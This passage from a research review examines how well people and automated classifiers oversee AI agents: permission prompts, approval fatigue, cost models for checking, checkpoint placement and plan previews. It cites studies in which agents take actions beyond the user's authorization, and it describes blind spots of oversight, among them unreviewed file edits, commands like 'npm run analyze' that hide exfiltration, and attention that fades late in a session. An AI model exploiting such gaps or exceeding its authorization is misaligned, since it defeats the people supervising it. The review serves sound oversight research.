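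Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve also starts from a generous catch rate, since even the model's exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of their sessions.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assumed a different curve, in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. One of their simulated experts starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines toward 50%. On image-classification tasks, a system that considered the expert's workload when choosing which cases to send them outperformed systems that assumed constant accuracy. Neither curve comes from people approving agents' actions, so a company can't use either to determine how many prompts are too many. Besides fatigue, d may be low because people tend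 to miss rare errors.

### Buying detection with time

The formula treats d and c as separate, but a reviewer can usually catch more by spending longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error and the average time to find it is κ minutes, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

Each extra minute therefore finds less than the one before. The reviewer should continue until another minute would prevent less than a minute's worth of expected loss. With L and the repair time R also in minutes, the best checking time is

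V = κ × ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(L − R).

When the agent's error rate is below p†, checking is not worthwhile. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, so p† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If 1% are wrong, less than a minute is enough. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer spends less time checking when the agent improves. In this model, quality improves only if the agent's error rate falls below p†, checking becomes easier, or the stakes rise.

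This assumes that reviewers know the error rate. Someone who believes it is 1% when it is really 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets ten times as many errors through. Once those errors are counted, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

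Gathering evidence that checking is no longer needed is also expensive. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a company would have to audit about 352 drafts and find no errors.

The value of c also includes more than the minutes spent on review. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay to other work that waits during a review, which raises the level of risk at which a review becomes worthwhile. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) assigns a higher attention cost to questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. In simulated customer-service tasks, limiting agents to between one and three questions cut this attention cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. The limit applied only to optional questions, not mandatory confirmations, so the result doesn't show that companies can remove approval gates with the same loss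 of reward.

### Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and waiting

The idea of calculating when software should interrupt someone is much older than language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated from the text of a message the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or acted.

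Horvitz assigned each option two utilities, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. The expected utility of acting, for example, is

p(G|E) × u(A, G) + [1 − p(G|E)] × u(A, ¬G),

where G is the goal, E the evidence in the email and A the action. The program chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility.

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if they want it and 1 if they don't, and asking is worth 0.9 if they want it and 0.8 if they don't. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 22%, act when it is above 89%, and ask in between. If the user is busy and asking is worth 0.2 less in both cases, the program should ask only between 44% and 67%. Horvitz also found that LookOut's users preferred to spend more time reading longer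 messages before accepting help, so the program waited longer to offer help with those messages.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. Before asking a question, the agent simulates the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated tasks including flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to include privacy harms and the burden of reversing mistakes.

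An approval gate often requires a harder judgment than LookOut did. Users know whether they want a meeting, but may not know whether a shell command will delete the wrong folder. Horvitz assigns a fixed value to asking in each case, with no separate term for wrong answers. This is reasonable for questions about preferences, but a model of permission prompts has to include the detection rate, because users may approve a harmful action they never wanted.

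### Placing checks in a longer task

Horvitz's model covers one decision at a time. In a long task, an early error can spoil everything after it, so a check may be worth more at one step than at another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a simple version of this effect by assuming that expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. Reviewing only some actions can then be best, and in one example reviewing about a fifth is best. The model gives the number of checks but not where to place them.

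In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) examine where to place checks. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks each, including booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most followed a sequence that the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. These participants compared the result with what they wanted and, if it looked wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it repeated that step and the ones after it.

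The model chooses checkpoints that minimize the expected time this takes. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is

T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error is at step m) × [diagnosis of steps i+1 to m + correction + redo of steps m to j + T*(m − 1)].

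The sum covers every step m where the first error could be. T*(k) is the shortest expected time remaining after the person has verified everything up to step k. The formula is recursive because each T* depends on the best choice of later checkpoints.

The algorithm therefore starts at the end, where there is always a check and T* is zero. It finds the best plan for the last step, then for the last two, and so on back to the beginning, reusing its previous results. Correction time does not affect the comparison because the person has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

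A hypothetical two-step task illustrates the trade-off. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

1. Take the second step alone, after the person has verified the first. The check takes 1 unit. With probability 0.1 the step is wrong, which adds 1 unit of diagnosis, 1 of redo and a fresh start on that step. The expected time x satisfies x = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + x), so x is about 1.33.
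2. Checking after each step means doing this twice, which takes about 2.67 units.
3. With a single check at the end, there is a 0.1 chance that the first step is wrong. That adds 1 unit of diagnosis, 2 of redo and a restart. There is a 0.09 chance that only the second is wrong, which adds 2 units of diagnosis, 1 of redo and the 1.33 units for checking that step again. So y = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + y) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), and y is about 1.88.

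Repeating the calculation with less reliable steps reverses the ranking:

| Chance that each step succeeds | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.62 | about 5.7 | about 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 |

These figures assume that the person keeps the same policy after an error. The full recursion allows a switch to the better policy, which slightly lowers the worse policy's total in each case (from 2.67 to 2.59 and from 8.5 to 8.25) but does not change which policy is better.

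In longer tasks, the best schedule is usually somewhere between checking after every step and checking only at the end. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which four consecutive steps were less reliable than the rest, and the model concentrated its checks there. When all steps were equally reliable, it placed a check after nearly every step if the success rate was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end if the rate was 99%.

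### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers fixed the agents' speed and planted errors based on real agents' failures. Each participant used both schedules in all three settings, with the error in the same position each time.

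Intermediate checks cut average completion time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. Participants made more checks, but each took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. They also spent 17% less time diagnosing errors and 22% less redoing work. The reduction in completion time was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but completion time rose by 4.5% when the error came late. In the survey afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

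This is good evidence that checking partway through can reduce rework, but the 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. It comes only from runs with a planted error, which made up six of each participant's seven runs. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. The experiment also didn't test other intermediate schedules with people, such as a check every four steps. In simulation, the researchers' schedule was slightly faster than the best of the schedules with randomly placed checkpoints.

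### What the checkpoint model leaves out

The model assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one, and that once a person approves a step, everything before it is correct. This did not always hold in the formative study, where participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed that the Overcooked game was going wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

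If people miss errors, minimizing time becomes a poor objective. In the two-step task, a person who approves everything without looking never spends time diagnosing or redoing work, so they finish in exactly 1 unit, compared with 1.88 for a careful reviewer. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference but do not report what share of the planted errors participants missed, so their experiment cannot show whether intermediate checks improve the detection rate.

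The assumed success rate of human review also affects the results of other models. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a company must send to human reviewers to reach a required level of reliability. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person. A less reliable reviewer makes a gate less worthwhile in the net-benefit formula, but increases the amount of review needed to meet a fixed reliability target.

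The checkpoint model also requires a clear difference between right and wrong. In two of the five missed cases, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was debatable whether that was an error. A person may also accept the hotel at one checkpoint and reject it at the next, after seeing the total cost. The model cannot represent this change of mind because approval at a checkpoint settles every earlier step. It is therefore better suited to refunds that must match an invoice than to travel plans.

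The model counts only time, so a wrong payment is equivalent to a badly cropped image that the agent can redo in ten seconds. At 99% success per step, the only check in a 16-step task would come at the end, when about 15% of runs would contain an error and any payment would already have gone out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding money and risk to the redo cost, or requiring checks before high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

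Suppose the second step of the two-step task is a payment, and recovering each wrong payment costs an extra K units. At a success rate of 0.9, a single check at the end then costs about 1.88 + 0.22K, while checking after each step costs 2.67 + 0.11K. Once K exceeds about 7, checking before the payment as well is better, even though the agent is reliable enough for a single check when time is the only cost.

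## Experiments on approving single actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct measurement of how often people stop a dangerous action at a permission prompt, in the article announcing auto mode as Claude Code's new default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but weren't told which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

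The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row is relevant to whether a company should have a person check the actions that an automated reviewer allows. The testers stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. With the risk and costs of the earlier net-benefit example, a person who reviews every action that such a classifier allows would have to catch about 91% of the remaining harmful ones for the benefits of the reviews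 to cover their costs.

The sample is large enough to leave little uncertainty from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16% for the testers' detection rate. The main doubt is whether the test resembles ordinary work.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers worked in a supplied environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they may reasonably have assumed that the setup was disposable. People who could lose weeks of their own work to a deleted project folder would probably stop more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But other features of the study may have raised the rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a refund of 84.00 that should be 8.40. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

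Anthropic was also defending a product change. The vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, and the results depend heavily on which ones were chosen. Auto mode's rules target destructive and irreversible actions, so a set of clearly dangerous commands would favor it.

Results were very different in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code on a less favorable set of 128 tasks. The user's aim was clear in these tasks, but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. In cleanup tasks, where agents often edited a file directly when the expected command was unavailable, auto mode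 missed 92.9% of the unauthorized actions.

On the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, its detection rate was 29.7% and its false-stop rate was 31.9%, so its decisions were almost uninformative. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks for their ambiguity and tested the April version, so their 81% doesn't estimate everyday performance any better than Anthropic's 11%. They also didn't test people, who might have done just as badly on the same tasks.

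Anthropic also reports no false-stop rate in the August study for either the testers or the classifier. The nearest figure for auto mode is the 0.4% in Anthropic's March engineering report. If that still holds, auto mode separated dangerous commands from ordinary ones very well, but that figure and the August results come from different versions and different work. For OpenAI's Codex, Trębacz and colleagues found that the automated reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Using this to estimate false stops assumes that the users' approvals were correct, which is generous if people approve most dangerous commands.

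If the testers had also refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, they would have been no better than chance at picking out the harmful ones. They probably did better, because Claude Code users refuse only about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, though those users are different people doing different work.

### The 11% that auto mode allowed

The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, but he accepted that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

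The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 116. Someone who switches from prompts to auto mode would therefore have to encounter about eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through. This could happen, because auto mode lets an agent work for hours without a pause and so take many more actions. Auto mode's one-in-nine chance of approving a dangerous command is also high when that command would destroy a customer database, even though the testers' rate was higher.

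Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a narrower question than whether automated review beats human review. A person who reliably catches 95% of dangerous commands would do worse by switching to auto mode. The study can't show how many people are that reliable, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The 13.6% catch rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could look for careful reviewers and give them the important decisions, but this would help only in the first case, because in the second all reviewers are equally careful.

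### The decline within a session

Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but the study can't rule out other causes. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between groups, not a change within any one tester. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts in a session, so the late group may have contained more careless reviewers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. A better design would randomly assign testers to see the command as, say, their 5th or 55th prompt, and would count those who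 quit before reaching it.

Even a real decline could come from learning rather than tiredness. If the prompts were independent draws from the same source, a tester who had seen 50 harmless ones in a row could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% are dangerous. By the logic of Lijo's model, the tester should then check less. This matters in practice because a break might restore a tired reviewer's attention but wouldn't change the mind of one who has concluded that the prompts are always harmless.

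The decline also explains few of the misses. Had all 1,053 testers stopped dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses. On these numbers, even if a company cut its prompts enough to keep reviewers at the early rate, they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

### People who know they are looking for danger

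People catch a much higher share of dangerous requests when spotting them is the whole task. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game. Players are warned that some of a coding agent's commands are threats, then approve or deny them against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two in three of these.

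The players missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, and 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that reads a file of cloud passwords. They had chosen to play a security game, so they probably knew more than most people. Still, they recognized most of the plainly destructive commands under time pressure, so many of Anthropic's testers probably missed theirs because they weren't reading closely, rather than because they couldn't tell what the command would do.

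35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time, and one that selects a company's internal software source 59% of the time.

The command that fooled players most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script also sent data to an outside address. The script's text appeared in the agent's history, just above the prompt, yet players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran hostile code.

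Wauters also checked whether players' performance declined during a run. However many commands players completed, their misses fell over the first few and rose again toward the end, much as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues assumed in their simulations. But a run lasted only about ten decisions on average and ended when time ran out, so hurry explains the late misses at least as well as fatigue does.

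An experiment without that clock separates what people notice from what the prompt tells them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example in which a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoice rows. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

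The study's 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action stopped 45% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones. Adding the action's exact details raised the share of unsafe requests stopped to 56.7%. A third version, which also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, raised it to 67.5%, but people using it also stopped 12.5% of legitimate requests. A large share of the misses with the conventional prompt therefore seem to have happened because it left out information people needed, so reading it more carefully would not have prevented them.

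The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 with the full log, and participants rated the work with the full log as considerably more demanding. At those speeds, 80 refund prompts would take about 22 minutes with the short description and 51 with the full log.

The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but described the combined effect of the agent's steps in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants using it stopped 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of legitimate ones, with a median time of 33.2 seconds. The adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval: 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better), which could be chance with only 20 people per interface. Participants missed seven of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, whether they used the log or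 the fourth interface.

### Permission rules written in advance

If people answer repeated prompts poorly, they could instead decide once. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned work, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

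One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. People in the third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran without a prompt.

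| | Approval of every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every prompt (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between the rule writers and the group with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions was high in all three groups (94.1% with approval of every action and 96.9% with automated review), so the rules didn't lead to a large gain in useful work. Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the 13-second saving in total time could easily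 be due to chance.

Deciding in advance therefore did worse than answering prompts, mainly because participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The assistant then made 199 requests for overreach actions, and participants approved 133 (66.8%). Those who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of the same kinds of request.

Part of that difference is selection, since people who firmly objected to an action could rule it out beforehand and never see the prompt. But selection can't explain the lower overall protection, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. The way Yan recruited the groups can't explain it either. Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, but among those assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the group asked to approve each action was wider, at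 25 points. People may have relaxed because they had already set up a safeguard, but the study can't establish the reason.

Firm rules helped somewhat where participants wrote them. They applied to 46 overreach actions without a prompt and blocked 31 of them, but they also blocked 11 required actions. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreach actions per person without blocking any required ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known when they wrote the rules that it would block no required actions, and "never" is risky for a broad category. For example, "never delete anything" also prevents the assistant from removing a duplicate file.

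Some of the approved overreach actions may not have been mistakes, however. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, and 88% of the people who answered every prompt approved it. It is more troubling that participants sometimes approved actions they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked everyone about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule writer answered "never" to such a question but later received a prompt for the matching overreach action. They approved 24 of these prompts, although the whole session took about 11 minutes. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling did not alert them to the problem.

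### Attention to repeated requests

The detection rates in these experiments vary nearly fivefold, and so do the conditions under which people were asked:

| | What the person was doing | Share of requests that were harmful or unauthorized | Detection rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding work | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Reviewing requests | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |
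| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | Looking for threats | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

People caught far more when reviewing was their job and bad requests came often. The experiments also used different people and different actions, so we can't tell from the table how much either condition contributed. Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment that keeps the requests the same and varies only the share of harmful ones, which would help. Anthropic's design is the closest to ordinary work with an agent, where the user is busy with something else and dangerous commands are rare. Despite the artificial stakes, its 13.6% is a better guide to that situation than the higher rates.

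Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more discerning in Yan's experiment. Automated review cut the prompts from 18 to ten and raised the share that involved overreach from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked slightly less of the overreach than those who saw every prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help people who face hundreds. But the result suggests that some people approve an unwanted action because the request sounds reasonable when they read it, which fewer prompts would not change.

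Only Anthropic's sessions were long enough to show much about how people handle a fiftieth request, and nobody in them faced a second dangerous command. Three of the four designs followed each person for no more than one session, and Wauters's did not track individual players across repeated games. A developer who has approved the same kind of command every day for a month may be less attentive than the testers who stopped 5% of dangerous commands, or may know the project well enough to notice when a command doesn't belong.

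## Experiments on approving plans and supervising a running agent

A plan preview replaces dozens of permission prompts with one early decision, but the person has to recognize a flaw from a description alone. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this by having 248 participants from an online research platform each use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as riskier (making two currency trades, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair) and three as less risky (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

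The researchers assigned participants to four groups of 60 to 64 people, according to whether they took part in planning, execution, both or neither. Those involved in planning could add, delete, split or reword steps. Those involved in execution saw one proposed action at a time and could let it proceed, give feedback, or choose another action and fill in its details themselves. People with no role in a stage had to accept what the agent produced. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct.

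| Task | Agent's plan (of 5) | After user editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: planning only | Correct: execution only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
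| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The "planning only" group, which is the closest to a plan preview followed by an unattended run, had the lowest average. However, the differences between the four averages were not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that human involvement made little difference overall, helping on some tasks and hurting on others.

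### How editing repaired one plan and damaged others

The agent's currency plan put two trades into one step. The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent made only one of the trades, and no participant who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step in two. The tutorial had explained the rule, but only about one in eight or ten of them ended up with both trades done.

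The three correct plans already had the top score, so editing could only lower it. The success rate also fell, from 95% to 75%, when people edited the alarm plan and the agent then ran unattended. One likely cause is that deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, which held details, such as times, that the agent needed for its actions. Participants used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and someone who feels that way may delete a line that seems redundant but that the agent needs.

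Sensible-looking edits to a plan can also make coding agents perform worse. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on real software bugs with eight variations of a standard plan. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. Removing a step lowered performance even for agents that usually skipped that step. Adding a reasonable step, such as running the project's existing tests at the start, could also lower performance if it didn't fit how the model tended to work. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

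Involving people in execution helped most clearly on the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people check each action raised the share of correct trips from 6% to 23% among those who had accepted the agent's plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it. Even with these checks, more than three-quarters of the trips were wrong.

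Participants involved in planning reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in execution also raised the reported workload. The researchers paid the group that did both for 10 minutes more than the estimated 30. People were also less confident about a stage they had taken part in than people who had left everything to the agent. This lower confidence could have been useful if it had applied to the flawed plans.

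### Why plausible plans misled people

He et al. asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and called the answer calibrated if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The share of calibrated answers was 50% or 51% in every group. For trust in the finished execution, the share was between 64% and 66% in every group, excluding tasks where editing had made the plan worse. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the execution.

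The 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans all rated the same six. On average, about 13% of them distrusted a flawed plan and about the same share distrusted a correct one, so their distrust was almost no help in identifying the flawed plans.

The researchers' labels are open to dispute, because participants were asked about the outcome and a plan's quality didn't always predict it. The agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time from a "flawed" plan, and almost always got the trip to Japan wrong from a "correct" one. Even when the tasks are sorted by outcome, the participants' judgments look poor. In the group with no involvement, distrust averaged 13% both for the three tasks that the agent usually failed and for the three that it usually completed. Saying that one distrusts a plan is also easier than rejecting it, and mistakes in this simulation cost participants only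 a bonus of a few pence.

The researchers attribute this to the plans looking right. Each was a neat, numbered list that covered most of what the user had asked for. A person comparing the list with the request would find both currency trades in it. But to see the flaw, they had to work out how the software would turn a line of text into an action, which the plan didn't show. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple clearly needed another look. The researchers suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step.

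The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. A current agent would be unlikely to lose one of two trades in this way. The findings about human reviewers may be less outdated, because better models write more polished plans with fewer and subtler flaws, which gives a reader less reason for suspicion and makes the remaining flaws harder to find.

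### Preventing problematic actions and correcting them

In a later experiment with 48 participants, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for overseeing agents on the live web (*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*). They define a strategy by how it divides decisions between the user and the agent (its delegation structure) and how closely it involves the user (its engagement level). In the refund task, for example, a manager could set the rules in a plan and leave the rest to the agent, or leave the rules to the agent and approve each payment.

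Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at intervening to the same degree when such an action became visible during the run. Across the experiment, the choice of strategy affected the number of problematic actions users faced more reliably than their ability to correct them.

A plan preview can reduce harm even when it leaves the user's detection rate unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 actions are problematic and the user stops 30% of them, so seven get through. If the preview reduces the ten to six and the user still stops 30%, about four get through. The benefit is limited, though, because the user still misses 70% of the problematic actions that remain.

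The study's interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest that correction was weak because users needed more than a stop button. They intervened when they could recognize, while the agent was running, that the situation required their judgment. No single strategy got the best ratings from users. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on the context.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

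Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs that make a risky moment hard to recognize, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, confusingly worded questions and items added to a shopping cart unnoticed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation.

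Participants simulated supervision by watching a recording of Operator at work, with its written updates beside the browser. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. Participants could pause to examine something, but they couldn't take over and correct the agent's work.

In ten of the 16 tasks Tang and colleagues tested, people avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. Supervisors did equally well in four tasks, where everyone already avoided the trick, and worse in two. The paper reports that supervisors were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks, which is a slightly stronger claim than its percentages support. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and from 46% to 82% for trick questions, but fell from 40% to 25% on a site that misled people into thinking they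 had to register. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

The comparison also gives the supervisor credit for the agent's own choices. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Splitting the results along that line gives these averages:

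| | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 patterns that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 patterns where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

A supervisor who did nothing would probably have scored well on the first 11. A human decision mattered on the five in the second row, where supervisors let the manipulation succeed nearly half the time. They still did clearly better than people working alone, who fell for it about two times in three.

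Part of the improvement came from participants ending tasks early. They often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never noticed. Because every site contained a dark pattern, stopping early usually counted as a success. Without honest sites for comparison, the experiment couldn't measure how often these supervisors would have abandoned ordinary purchases.

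Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of trash bags, but later returned to the site and realized the bags might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the written updates and the browser, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest item.

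Participants usually let the agent continue unless something surprised them. When it asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always checked what it was about to do. These requests were rare and came at obvious turning points, unlike the frequent permission prompts in a coding session. But a consent box the agent left ticked on an earlier page doesn't surprise anyone, and the final order page may not mention it.

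### Help from simulated and real users

If continuous supervision wears people out, an agent could ask for help only when it needs it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) evaluated this approach in *Magentic-UI*, using Microsoft's research system of the same name, whose agent can ask questions after the user has approved the plan. They ran it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and writing code. Language models played the role of users.

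| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With an equally strong model that had notes on the solution | 51.9% | 10% |

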